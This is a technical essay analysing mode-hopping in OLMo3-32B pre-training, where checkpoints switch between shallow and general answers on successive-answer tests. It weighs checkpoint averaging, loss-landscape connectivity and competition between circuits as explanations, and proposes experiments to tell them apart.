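Wen and colleagues reasoned that merging checkpoints very close together would probably do little, so they chose five consecutive checkpoints along the oscillating curves. The table of correlations supports that choice. They tested the merged models only on the successive-answer tests, which use number words, letters, and sums whose answers go up by one or two.

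Wen and colleagues present the result as a plot and conclude that merging can "only mitigate but not fix" the hopping, without stating how much it shrank. In the abstract, as in the blog version they published in May, they make the stronger claim that checkpoint averaging cannot fix mode-hopping. They tested one window size on one model, which is not enough to show that averaging cannot fix it. Nemotron 3 Ultra's developers average over a window about six times as long as the 80B tokens spanned by five checkpoints saved 20B tokens apart.

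Measuring the merged models' loss or their scores on ordinary benchmarks would be a useful control. If these improved as they did for Ling-mini, the merge removed the usual noise, and the remaining hopping would need another source. If they did not, the merge may have been too weak.

Simple arithmetic shows how a single collapse can survive. Suppose four of the five checkpoints resemble the one at 2.17T tokens, with a mean margin of +0.88s, where s is the spread of margins across the test sums. The fifth resembles the collapsed checkpoint, at −2.9s. If margins average linearly and the spread stays the same, the merged model has a mean margin of

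(4 × 0.88s − 2.9s)/5 = 0.12s,

which corresponds to an accuracy of about 55%. The collapsed checkpoint's margin could be lower still, because a score of 0% sets only an upper limit. At −5s, the merged model would score about 38%.

With overlapping windows, five merges in a row would contain the collapsed checkpoint, so a single dip to 0% would become a wider dip to around 40% or 50%. The curve would show a collapse that was mitigated but not fixed, whatever its cause.

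### How much hopping noise should leave

The same reasoning applies to a whole run. Let M be the long-run average of a checkpoint's mean margin and t its standard deviation across checkpoints. If the mean margin follows a normal distribution, the share of checkpoints with a negative mean margin, which mostly give the shallow answer, is Φ(−M/t). Averaging N independent checkpoints leaves M unchanged and divides t by √N, so the share becomes Φ(−√N · M/t).

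| M/t | Single checkpoints on the wrong side | Average of 5, independent | Average of 5, relaxation time 10,000 steps | Average of 20, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1% | 12% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 13% | 28% | 1% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 69% | 87% | 72% | 99% |

Averaging five checkpoints nearly eliminates wrong-side results only if the noise is independent and M is at least about as large as t. At M/t = 0.5, about one merge in eight still falls on the wrong side. At M = 0, averaging moves the margins closer to zero, but they change sign as often as before, at least among merges that share no checkpoints. If the centre lies on the shallow side, averaging makes the general answer less common.

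If a model hops often on a test, M is probably close to zero, because a large positive or negative M would keep the model in one mode. Wen and colleagues merged checkpoints along curves that visibly oscillate, which is where averaging is least able to prevent hopping.

Ordinary noise would therefore produce partial mitigation over a wide range of values, but so would other causes. For example, if the particular text in each training window tipped the balance between two circuits, averaging would also partly cancel the effects of different windows. The merge gives little reason to prefer either explanation.

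If checkpoints fluctuated quickly and independently around a centre well inside the general mode, averaging five of them should have stopped the hopping. Some hopping remains, which weakens this version of the noise hypothesis. It suggests that the centre lies close to the boundary, that the fluctuations are correlated, that a few collapses are very deep, or that the margin does not average linearly.

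### Varying the merge

Researchers could distinguish several of these possibilities without new training. The simplest test compares each merged model's margin with the average margin of the five checkpoints merged to make it. If the two agree, averaging the margins is enough to explain the remaining hopping. Otherwise, something about the region between the checkpoints also affects the merged model's margin, and the noise model above is too simple.

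Nishida and colleagues also compared averaging the checkpoints' weights with taking a majority vote among their answers on tasks with fixed options. Both methods steadied the scores. Voting steadied individual answers more than averaging did, though averaging raised the scores more. Voting keeps the five models separate, so a region of high loss between them cannot affect the result. If voting reduced mode-hopping far more than averaging did, the problem would lie in combining the weights.

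Changing the number and spacing of checkpoints would test whether the noise is correlated between them. If the noise is independent, averaging N checkpoints should reduce the spread of the margins by a factor of √N whatever the spacing, which is 2.2 for five checkpoints and 4.5 for twenty. If the relaxation time is 10,000 steps, averaging five checkpoints would leave 84% of the spread when they are 20B tokens apart and 48% when they are 200B tokens apart. The wider window spans 800B tokens, so the average would lag 400B tokens behind the newest checkpoint, and drift could confuse the comparison.

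These tests should report the margin as well as accuracy. When M is close to zero, averaging can shrink the fluctuations considerably while accuracy keeps crossing 50%, so a plot of accuracy alone would understate the merge's effect.

### Lowering the learning rate

OLMo3-32B's own schedule provides another check. Its learning rate fell sevenfold, from about 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ at 2.17T tokens to about 6 × 10⁻⁵ at the end of pre-training. In the one-weight model, the typical displacement t is proportional to the square root of the learning rate once the weight has had time to settle, so t should fall by about 62% if nothing else changes. A test with M/t = 0.5 at 2.17T tokens would then have M/t = 1.3 by the end, and its share of wrong-side checkpoints would fall from 31% to 9%.

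If noise causes the hopping, the curves should therefore fluctuate less late in training, with each test settling on the side where its centre lies. Merging should also help less towards the end, as it did in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. If the margins swing as widely at 5T tokens as they did at 2T, the learning rate is probably not controlling the swings.

Evidence from late in training leans towards persistent hopping. Wen and colleagues report that it continues after trillions of tokens, and the good checkpoint at 4.5T and the bad one at 4.9T differ consistently across the suite. The learning rate at these checkpoints was only about 30% and 23%, respectively, of its value at 2.17T. But Wen and colleagues chose the two checkpoints for their contrast, so the difference between them is weak evidence of the typical spread. Calculating t and the wrong-side share from existing scores, separately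 for each trillion tokens, would show whether hopping persists.

Lowering the learning rate gradually over trillions of tokens is still a weak test, because the model also learns a great deal in that time and M may change. A better experiment would lower the rate quickly, starting from the three checkpoints in the central example. Each run would load its checkpoint's saved Adam state and train on the same 100B tokens while the rate fell linearly to zero.

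In directions with a relaxation time of 1,000 steps, less than 1% of the original difference between the copies would remain by the end. If noise in these directions caused the collapse, all three copies should finish with nearly the same margin. With a relaxation time of 10,000 steps, about 55% of the difference would remain, so the collapsed copy might recover only partly. A longer decay would then bring the copies closer together.

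A well-funded academic group could afford this. Ettinger and colleagues trained the 32B model on two 100B-token runs in its next stage, using 512 GPUs for each, and then merged the results. This took about a day and a half in total. At their price of $2 per GPU-hour, a run of that length costs roughly $37,000, so all three copies would cost about $110,000.

Repeating the decay from one checkpoint with several random samples of text would show how much the outcome depends on the data. If some runs finished in the general mode and others in the shallow mode, both by large margins, that would rule out fast noise around a single centre. The explanation could still be slow wandering, or two separate low-loss regions that a short decay cannot connect.

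## What the averaging result says about the loss landscape

It is tempting to read the averaging result as evidence that the weights jump between separate regions of the loss landscape. Wen and colleagues don't go that far. They conclude only that standard optimization dynamics do not explain the hopping. The further step would need an argument like this:

1. If a run's checkpoints scatter around one low-loss centre, their average lies near that centre.
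2. Models near the centre all behave alike.
3. The averaged models still hop.
4. Therefore the checkpoints belong to separate low-loss regions.

The first premise fails if five checkpoints are too few or too strongly correlated. Nothing about how models train supports the second, because training lowers the loss, and the loss may be the same on both sides of a boundary in behaviour. Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because the checkpoints could be scattered around a single moving centre.

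### Three pictures

A basin is a connected region of weight space where the loss is low, and a barrier is the higher loss that separates two basins. The landscape around the hopping checkpoints could take at least three forms.

In the first, the general-mode checkpoints lie in one basin and the shallow-mode checkpoints in another. Averaging checkpoints from both produces a model that lies between them and may be bad at everything.

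In the second case, both modes occur within one low-loss region. An averaged model then has a low loss, and its mode depends on which side of the behavioural boundary it lands on.

In the third, the region around which the checkpoints scatter moves during training, and the model's behaviour changes with it. The loss landscape stays fixed because OLMo3's training data mixture does not change, but the model moves to a different part of it.

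| Picture | Loss of an averaged model | Behaviour of an averaged model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate basins | Raised when the window mixes the two modes, normal otherwise | Possibly damaged when the window mixes modes, otherwise the mode of the window |
| One connected region | Low, whatever the mixture | The mode of the side on which the average lands |
| A moving region | Low, apart from a small lag behind the newest checkpoint | Roughly that of a checkpoint from the middle of the window |

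All three allow averaged models to hop between modes. Even if the basins are separate, the checkpoints in one averaging window may all come from the first basin and those in a later window may all come from the second.

The loss of the averaged models could distinguish the first picture from the other two, but Wen and colleagues do not report it, so their merging experiment neither shows a barrier nor rules one out. Accuracy is a poor substitute because it would be similar with or without a barrier. By the earlier estimate, merging one collapsed checkpoint with four good ones would give an accuracy of about 55% if the margins simply average. A merged model ruined by landing on a barrier would score at chance, about 50%.

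### An example with two variables

Suppose a model has only two weights, x and y. Its loss is ½x², so y has no effect on the loss, but the model gives the general answer when y is positive and the shallow answer when y is negative. Here are six made-up checkpoints and two averages:

| Model | x | y | Loss | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.020 | General |
| Checkpoint 2 | −0.3 | −3 | 0.045 | Shallow |
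| Checkpoint 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.005 | General |
| Checkpoint 4 | −0.1 | 2 | 0.005 | General |
| Checkpoint 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.020 | General |
| Checkpoint 6 | −0.1 | −4 | 0.005 | Shallow |
| Average of 1 to 5 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.0002 | General |
| Average of 2 to 6 | −0.04 | −0.6 | 0.0008 | Shallow |

Averaging works very well here by the usual standard, since both averages have a far lower loss than any single checkpoint, but the two averages are in different modes. Unless an average's value of y is exactly zero, the averaged model is in one mode or the other. Averaging can change how often each mode occurs but cannot eliminate the modes. The landscape also has no barriers.

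We can add one by making the loss ½x² + h(1 − y²)². The loss now has two minima, at y = 1 and y = −1, with a barrier of height h between them. If all five checkpoints in a window sit at the same minimum, so does their average, and its penalty is zero. If four sit at one minimum and one at the other, the average has y = ±0.6 and a penalty of 0.41h. With a three-to-two split, the penalty is 0.92h.

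If the modes lie in separate basins, merged models should therefore have higher loss when the checkpoints being averaged come from different modes, and the highest loss when the mixture is nearly even. Anyone with the merged OLMo3-32B models could check this by measuring their loss on a sample of ordinary text.

### How little the loss may register

In the two-variable example, the loss is completely blind to the mode. Real pre-training may come close, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose that the choice between continuing a count and doing the sum matters for one token in a million, and that a switch changes the loss on that token by 5 nats. The mean loss then changes by

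5 / 1,000,000 = 0.000005 nats.

A change of 0.000005 nats in the mean loss is practically impossible to detect. If the difference in loss between two checkpoints varied from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, estimating the mean difference to within half that change would take about 14 billion tokens. The figure of one in a million is only an illustration. If the choice mattered for one token in a thousand, the mean would change by 0.005 nats, and about 14,000 tokens would give the same relative precision.

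A barrier could be just as hard to detect. If a model halfway between the two modes had 5 nats more loss on those rare tokens and the same loss elsewhere, the barrier would be 0.000005 nats high. Its slope would be tiny compared with the gradient noise, so it would barely confine the weights. At that scale, it makes no practical difference whether the modes lie in separate basins or in one connected region.

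*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* shows that a smooth average can hide sudden changes on individual examples. Chang, Tu and Bergen trained five GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, saved 222 checkpoints of each, and tracked the loss on one million individual tokens from unseen text. The loss varied less on frequent tokens than on rare ones.

The sudden changes were also consistent across the five runs, even though each run started from different random weights and saw the data in a different order. This suggests that many of the changes depend on the stage of training rather than on chance events in a single run, which fits a moving region better than random wandering. But late in training the checkpoints were up to 25,000 steps apart, so a collapse and recovery like OLMo3-32B's, which took about 4,800 steps, could have happened between two checkpoints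 and been missed.

We also cannot tell from nearly equal losses alone whether two models are in the same region of the loss landscape. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with paired copies of a small model, the copies from the sensitive checkpoint began almost identical. After 1,000 steps, they had drifted apart by about 40% of the overall size of their weights, but their losses on held-out text still differed by at most 0.06 nats.

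### Linear mode connectivity

Researchers usually measure the loss along the straight line between two models. The models have linear mode connectivity if the loss does not rise appreciably along that line. "Mode" here means a low-loss solution, not a way of answering. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) also requires the two models to have comparable losses.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used the idea to ask when random data order stops mattering. They trained an image classifier for a while, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the data in a different random order. Then they measured the error at 30 points along the line between the finished copies. They counted the copies as connected if the error along the line stayed less than 2 percentage points above the average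 error of the two copies.

When they made the copies at the very start of training, the error between them rose to the level of random guessing in all but the smallest network. The barrier disappeared when they made the copies later, after 3% of training for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and after 20% for the larger ResNet-50. From then on, different data orders led to the same linearly connected region.

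The central example of mode-hopping begins almost 40% of the way through OLMo3-32B's pre-training. If large language models followed the pattern Frankle and colleagues found in image classifiers, checkpoints from that point onwards should be connected. But Frankle and colleagues trained their classifiers for many passes over a fixed dataset, so their percentages may not apply to large language models.

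Training may have gone around a barrier on the straight line rather than over it. Separately trained networks with such a barrier between them are often also connected by a curved path of low loss. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) explains that a straight path of low loss typically requires either that the models share their early training or that the weights of one are rearranged to match the other.

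### When basins match strategies

Separate basins sometimes correspond to different ways of solving a task. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared many copies of BERT, an early language model, that McCoy and co-workers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in data order and the starting weights of the final layer.

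One shortcut in this task is to answer yes whenever the two sentences share the same words. It works for "The dog scared the cat" and "The cat was scared by the dog", but fails if the second sentence is "The dog was scared by the cat". All the copies did about equally well on ordinary test data, but some relied on the shortcut much more than others.

Juneja and colleagues compared the five copies that resisted the shortcut best with the five that resisted it worst. Pairs within each group were well connected, but pairs from different groups tended to have a barrier between them, even in the loss on ordinary data. The researchers also sorted the models into two clusters by their connections. A model's position relative to the clusters had a correlation of 0.674 with its accuracy on sentences that defeat the shortcut, compared with only 0.242 for the sharpness of the loss around the model.

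The work of Juneja and colleagues is the best precedent for explaining mode-hopping by separate basins, but it also counts against that explanation. They followed models through training on a similar task about paraphrases and found that the basins trapped them. Models near the boundary sometimes crossed over, while those deep inside a cluster became more firmly settled. OLMo3-32B, by contrast, left the general mode and returned to it within a few thousand steps. A higher learning rate might carry weights out of a basin that would trap a BERT model, but basins this easy to leave would explain little about why a model stays in one mode.

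Behaviour also varied within a single basin. Along the lines between the weights of pairs of shortcut-using models, the loss on sentences that defeat the shortcut was much lower in the middle than at the ends, though accuracy did not always improve. Averaging within one basin can therefore change how a model handles unusual inputs.

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) examined the same question with image classifiers. They added a small box to the training pictures, whose position gave away the correct label. Networks trained on these pictures learned to use the box, so moving it at random ruined their predictions. Networks trained without the box learned to recognize the object and were unaffected. Lubana and colleagues found curved low-loss paths between the two kinds of network but no straight ones, even after rearranging one network's neurons to match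 the other's.

"Mechanistic Mode Connectivity" defines two models as mechanistically similar if their predictions withstand the same changes to the input. This definition is based on behaviour and doesn't require tracing circuits. By this standard, the OLMo3-32B checkpoints at 2.17T and 2.19T tokens are dissimilar, because a counting pattern in the demonstrations severely degrades one checkpoint's answers but leaves the other's mostly unaffected.

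Based on their experiments, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two models must be mechanistically dissimilar if no low-loss straight line connects them, even after allowing for rearranged neurons. The converse does not hold. In a linear model y = Wx, for instance, every point on the straight line between two exact solutions is also an exact solution, whichever input features the two solutions use. A loss barrier between the two OLMo3-32B checkpoints would thus be evidence of different mechanisms, but the absence of one would not show that the mechanisms are the same.

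Lubana and colleagues regard connected but dissimilar models as mostly a theoretical exception. In their image experiments, however, the box often determined the label for most of the training set, so a model that had partly lost the ability to use the box did badly on most of its data. In pre-training text, few tokens depend on whether the model continues a count or does a sum, so connected but dissimilar models could easily be the norm.

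Other work also weakens the link between connectivity and similarity. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) cites Yunis and co-workers' finding that models within one low-loss region differed in function. It also reports that Frankle and colleagues found no simple correlation between linear connectivity and functional similarity.

### Different runs and different checkpoints of one run

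Much of the evidence for separate solutions comes from comparing different training runs. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, measured loss barriers between independently trained Pythia models. They then looked for transformations, such as reordering attention heads or rotating the internal coordinates, that align the two models' weights without changing either model's function.

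| Pythia model | Barrier before alignment (nats) | Barrier after alignment (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 9.89 | 0.86 |
| 160M | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| 410M | 4.99 | 0.37 |
| 1B | 4.60 | 0.23 |

Most of the original barrier therefore arose because the models stored similar functions in different coordinates. After alignment, OLMo-7B, an early relative of OLMo3, still had a significantly higher barrier than Pythia-6.9B. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initialization and optimization could all contribute to the difference.

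Neighbouring checkpoints of one run already share a coordinate system, so barriers as large as those in the middle column are unlikely between them. If a barrier of 4.6 nats separated the collapsed checkpoint at 2.19T from four good checkpoints, the penalty for merging all five would be about 1.9 nats in the two-minimum example, enough to severely degrade the merged model.

Separate runs can also end up with sharply different abilities. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition and counting, using 200 random seeds at each model size for addition and 250 for counting. They tested the models on sequences longer than any in training. At many sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one of runs that had learned a general method and one of runs that had not.

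Zhao and colleagues found two-peaked results in larger models too. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer, and continued training on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions. They repeated this with 20 random resets for each mixture. The finished models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, again formed clusters.

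These experiments make it plausible that training has more than one kind of outcome, with little in between. But each point in the clusters is the final score of a different run, so the results do not show that a single run can move from one cluster to the other. Zhao and colleagues also did not measure loss barriers.

*Trajectory Soup* (2026) separates the two kinds of variation using a quadratic model of the loss. Part of a run's excess loss comes from fluctuations between its checkpoints, and averaging within the run reduces that part. Another part comes from something the run fixes early and keeps throughout training. Averaging more checkpoints from the same run doesn't reduce this second part, but averaging across runs reduces both. For mode-hopping, this means that averaging OLMo3-32B's checkpoints moves the model towards the centre of its own run, which could lie near a behavioural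 boundary even if the centres of most other runs do not.

Within a single run, most of the evidence suggests that checkpoints are connected. Zhou and colleagues measured the loss between neighbouring checkpoints of a GPT-2 model, 500 steps apart, and found it lower in the middle than at either end. Between merged checkpoints, the loss simply fell from the older to the newer. Successful merges also suggest that checkpoints are connected. The developers of the Korean model A.X K2, for example, released an average of its last six checkpoints, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) says that such merges consistently outperform every checkpoint they combine. Those six checkpoints were only 25 steps apart, but the Ling-mini merges described earlier worked with checkpoints 20B tokens apart, the same spacing as in the central example.

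Models that share a training history are not always connected, though. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models generally remain connected to their base models. But for two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B that received heavy further pre-training on code or mathematics, the loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats along the line back to the base model. Those versions had moved to a different data mixture, whereas OLMo3-32B's mixture did not change between 2.17T and 2.19T tokens.

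The hopping checkpoints therefore most likely lie in one connected region, which may be moving. The evidence is indirect, because the pairs of checkpoints in these studies were not chosen to lie on opposite sides of a hop, and their loss measures would not show a barrier that affects only rare tokens.

### Measuring the line between two checkpoints

The direct test uses the published OLMo3-32B checkpoints at 2.17T and 2.19T tokens, with weights θ_A and θ_B. It mixes them in varying proportions,

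θ(s) = (1 − s)θ_A + sθ_B,

for values of s between 0 and 1. At each point, it measures the loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text and the margin on the 494 sums. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) gives a suitable recipe, with 51 evenly spaced points and a barrier defined as

B = max over s of [L(s) − ((1 − s)L_A + sL_B)].

This measures how far the loss rises above the straight line between its values at the two checkpoints. It suits checkpoints from different times better than Frankle and colleagues' comparison with the average of those two values, because it does not count a steady fall in loss from an older to a newer checkpoint as a barrier. The neurons do not need to be rearranged, since the checkpoints come from the same run.

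The formula can miss a small barrier inside a larger dip. This is a real risk here because the loss usually dips between neighbouring checkpoints. Suppose the loss is 2.00 nats at both ends, 1.95 a quarter of the way from each end, and 1.98 in the middle. The formula gives a barrier of zero, although the middle is 0.03 nats above the low points on either side. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) describes such bumps, which coincide with drops in accuracy, and measures them from the nearby low points instead. Juneja and colleagues' "convexity gap" also captures them, by taking the largest barrier on any part of the line.

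The test also needs a baseline. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) compares the line between a model and a slightly altered twin with the line between two unaltered twins. Here, the best controls would be pairs of neighbouring checkpoints that are both in the general mode.

| Loss along the line | Margin along the line | Picture it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Flat or dipping, as in the controls | Falls steadily | One region, in which behaviour varies gradually |
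| Flat or dipping, as in the controls | Holds, then drops within a short stretch | One region with a sharp behavioural boundary |
| Rises clearly above the controls | Any shape | Separate basins, at least along the straight line |

Moving one layer at a time could show where the behaviour changes, provided the loss stays low. Adilova and colleagues found that averaging a single layer of two networks seldom raises the loss much, even when averaging all the layers does. In a small GPT-like model, this held for most layers. A change in the margin after moving one layer is therefore unlikely to come from general damage to the model.

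All of this would take little compute. With two million tokens of text and test prompts at each of the 51 points, the main test would need about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or around five hours on one modern GPU running efficiently.

The loss along the line would be low whether the region moves or stays put, so measuring it cannot distinguish the two cases. To distinguish them, a researcher could adapt Frankle and colleagues' method by starting two copies from the checkpoint at 2.17T, with its saved Adam state, and training each on a different random sample of 20B tokens. By the earlier estimate, each copy would cost about $7,000.

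If both copies collapsed at about the same point as the original run, the collapse would be part of the path that training takes from 2.17T onwards, as in the moving-region picture. If only one collapsed and the loss stayed low along the line between them, the two modes would share one region, and the sample of text would have determined which mode each copy ended up in. It would then take many more copies to find out whether particular kinds of text make one mode more likely or the samples act only as noise.

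## Competition for capacity as the alternative explanation

Wen and colleagues think that particular text does matter. They attribute mode-hopping to circuits competing for a model's limited capacity, rather than to standard optimization dynamics. In May, they wrote that the data in each training window "decides which circuits win". In the September version, they wrote "may decide" in the abstract but still wrote "determines" in the introduction.

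The explanation combines four claims, any of which could fail without the others:

1. The model's capacity is too small for everything worth learning.
2. Shallow circuits form early in training.
3. General circuits have to compete with them for capacity.
4. The text in each training window tips the balance.

Wen and colleagues tested only the effect of the text in an experiment. Support for the other claims comes from their comparison of model sizes and from research on other models.

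### Is capacity scarce?

Experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a language model stores about 2 bits of information per parameter, or about 64 billion bits for OLMo3-32B. At a loss of 2 nats (2.9 bits) per token, the unpredictable part of 5.5T tokens is about 16 trillion bits, 250 times as much, so the model cannot memorize all of its training text. But a circuit for small subtractions probably needs only a tiny share of the 32 billion parameters, so it isn't obvious why the model would have to lose it.

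Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, worked out how a model could neglect something it has room for. They treat a fully trained model as the solution to a knapsack problem, in which each unit of capacity goes wherever it lowers the total loss most. Suppose a fraction r of the training text consists of facts, each with frequency p within that part. The rest is web text, on which the loss falls with capacity M as C + A·M^(−α). One more bit spent on the facts lowers the total loss by r·p, so the facts are worth learning only if

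r·p > (1 − r) · αA · M^(−α−1).

The right-hand side is how much the same bit of capacity would reduce the loss on web text. Near this threshold, a small change in the mixture can take the model from learning almost none of the facts to learning most of them.

Gu and colleagues found such thresholds when they trained Pythia models on web text mixed with invented biographies. A 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of the text or less, and improved steadily only above 30%. At 20%, its accuracy stayed near zero even after training on each biography about 3,000 times. The threshold can be very sharp. A 410-million-parameter model reached 39.8% accuracy when the mixture included a random 56.25% of a larger set of biographies, but almost zero when it included 62.5% and each biography appeared 10% less often. The researchers also found similar thresholds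 for the simple reasoning task of calculating the slope of a line between two points.

These results come from separate models, each trained on one fixed mixture, so they do not show a single model switching back and forth. If anything, the theory predicts that OLMo3 would settle, because a constant mixture has a constant best allocation. Repeated hopping would require the model to stay so close to a threshold that small differences between windows could push it across.

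Larger models have an advantage at equal token counts, which fits the capacity explanation. The advantage disappears at equal computation, but this is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems. The 7B model's entire run of 5.93T tokens uses only as much computation as the first 1.3T tokens of the 32B run, so the comparison excludes the period in which the central example occurs.

### Do shallow and general circuits compete?

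Small models often learn shallow rules first, as in the Pythia models that copied the wrong name before they learned to suppress it. The order can also be reversed, as in the two-layer network that first took labels from examples in the prompt (in-context learning) and later relied on memorized labels. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) had already reported this change in models of several sizes, while the training loss kept falling and the kind of data stayed the same.

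To explain the change, Singh and colleagues proposed a simple mathematical model in 2025. Besides the parts that the two strategies share, each has one of its own, a for the in-context strategy and d for the one that relies on memorized labels. Training minimizes

(L₁ + μ) · L₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖²,

where L₁ and L₂ are the errors of the two strategies. The last term is a penalty for having both, so growth in d pushes a towards zero. The constant μ gives the memorizing strategy a small advantage in the long run. The in-context strategy appears first because a has fewer dimensions and is faster to learn, but d eventually displaces it.

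According to the model, removing the long-run advantage should let the in-context strategy survive. Singh and colleagues tested this by making the relevant example in the prompt identical to the item the network had to label. In-context learning then persisted in both their small network and a 12-layer one.

This is good evidence that strategies inside one network can compete, but the switch went only one way, whereas OLMo3-32B switched back. The researchers first trained a network on data that only the memorizing strategy could solve, then moved to data that allowed both strategies. In-context learning appeared briefly when they changed the data at an early checkpoint, but not at all when they changed it later, because the memorizing strategy had fully formed and blocked it.

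Strategies can also compete without a shortage of capacity. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed a simplified model in which a gate chooses between an in-context predictor and a memorizing one. In-context learning can appear and fade in this model, depending on the data distribution. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) instead treats the switch between solutions as a form of Bayesian model selection.

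In mode-hopping, the circuits may compete for parameters or for control of the output. Scrambling the order of the demonstrations, so that their answers no longer count upwards, would show which. If the subtraction circuit was intact at 2.19T tokens but outweighed, the model should still solve the same 494 sums, whereas if the circuit had lost its parameters, the model should have become worse at subtraction in general. The smooth scores on mathematical word problems favour an intact circuit. This would mean that the circuits compete over the output, and limited capacity may have little to do with the collapse.

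### Unstable rules in a controlled setting

The closest controlled parallel to mode-hopping is *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024), which trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. One possible rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main auxiliary verb. Both rules give the right question for "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only the second rule does, while the first gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

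The training questions fitted both rules. To influence which one the model learned, Qin and colleagues added 50,000 sentences that it only had to repeat. Sentences with a clause in the middle, like the one about the unicorn that doesn't sing, favoured the correct rule, and sentences with the clause at the end favoured the shortcut. The researchers trained 50 models with different random seeds on each mixture of sentences.

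Every model answered ordinary test questions perfectly and consistently. On questions that distinguish the rules, the stable runs settled at either 0% or 100%, while others swung widely between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. Mixing the two kinds of sentence produced more unstable runs. So did an intermediate variety of sentence structures:

| Distinct structures in the repeated sentences | Typical result |
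|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable, but the model memorizes particular structures |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable |
| 50 or more | Stable, and the model follows the correct rule |

The table covers sentences that favour the correct rule. When nearly all the sentences favoured the shortcut instead, the same three regimes appeared, and with enough variety in the data the models settled on the shortcut.

As in OLMo3, results on ordinary tests stayed steady despite large swings between a shallow rule and a general one. On the original data, every run adopted the shallow rule before some moved towards the general one, which supports the claim that shallow circuits form early. These experiments therefore make competition between rules a credible explanation for mode-hopping.

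The results give less support to the other parts of the hypothesis. The mixture influenced how likely a run was to be unstable, but it stayed the same throughout each run, and the models trained repeatedly on the same 100,000 examples, so something else determined when an unstable run switched. The seeds changed both the initial weights and the order of the data, so the results do not show which mattered. Some runs kept swinging even as the learning rate fell.

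Storage also does not seem to have been scarce. A network of this shape has about 19 million parameters, which could store 38 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. Even if the 100,000 examples averaged 20 words, drawn freely from the vocabulary of 72, they would contain only about 12 million bits. The estimate is crude, but it suggests that two rules can compete in a network with room to memorize all its data.

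### Steering the mode with selected data

Wen and colleagues tested the influence of training data by continuing the pre-training of an intermediate OLMo3-32B checkpoint on three subsets of its data. The model kept hopping on the first subset, which was a random sample. The other two consisted of data that had favoured either the shallow or the general answer on the "answer+1" test in the original run. On each of these, the hopping largely stopped and the model moved towards the answer that the data had favoured.

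Selected data can therefore steer the mode. The results also rule out the alternative explanation that training on any narrower subset makes a model more stable, because that would not explain why they went in opposite directions.

The experiment does not show that natural windows caused the hops in the original run. The selected text all pushes one way, unlike an ordinary window, which contains text that pushes both ways. The experiment also covers only one test and one starting checkpoint, and Wen and colleagues call it small-scale and preliminary.

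A dose-response experiment would help show whether the data in natural training varies enough to make the model switch. Researchers could mix the pattern-favouring text into random data at 1%, 3%, 10% or 30% of the total and measure how far the margin moves over 20B tokens. If the model switches only at 30%, the differences between ordinary windows are probably much too small to cause a switch.

### How much do training windows differ?

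The main objection to the hypothesis is that the text arrives in random order, so any two windows as large as 20B tokens should contain nearly the same mixture.

Ettinger and colleagues report that OLMo3's pre-training mix has 5.93T tokens in 3.87 billion documents, or about 1,530 tokens per document. A 20B-token window therefore holds about 13 million documents. If a type of document should occur n times in a window on average, random sampling makes the actual number vary by about √n, which is a fraction 1/√n of the expected number.

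This leaves almost no variation between broad sources. A window contains about 14,300 documents from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, give or take 0.8%, and 30,700 arXiv papers, give or take 0.6%. Rarer types vary more:

| Frequency of the type | Expected number per window | Typical variation | Effect each document needs for a 5-nat shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 13,000 | 0.9% | 0.04 nats |
| 1 in 100,000 | 130 | 9% | 0.4 nats |
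| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13 | 28% | 1.4 nats |

The last column divides 5 nats, the rough size of the shift in the central example, by the typical surplus of documents. For a type that occurs once in a million documents, the surplus is 3.6 documents, so each of them would have to move the margin by 1.4 nats on average across 494 sums. A single document in a batch of 8 million tokens is unlikely to have such a broad and lasting effect.

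The explanation has a different problem for common types. An effect of 0.04 nats per document adds up to about 570 nats over the 13,000 documents in a window, and an opposing effect of equal size would have to cancel this. Effects that strong would normally also return the margin to its balance point well within a window, damping the fluctuation.

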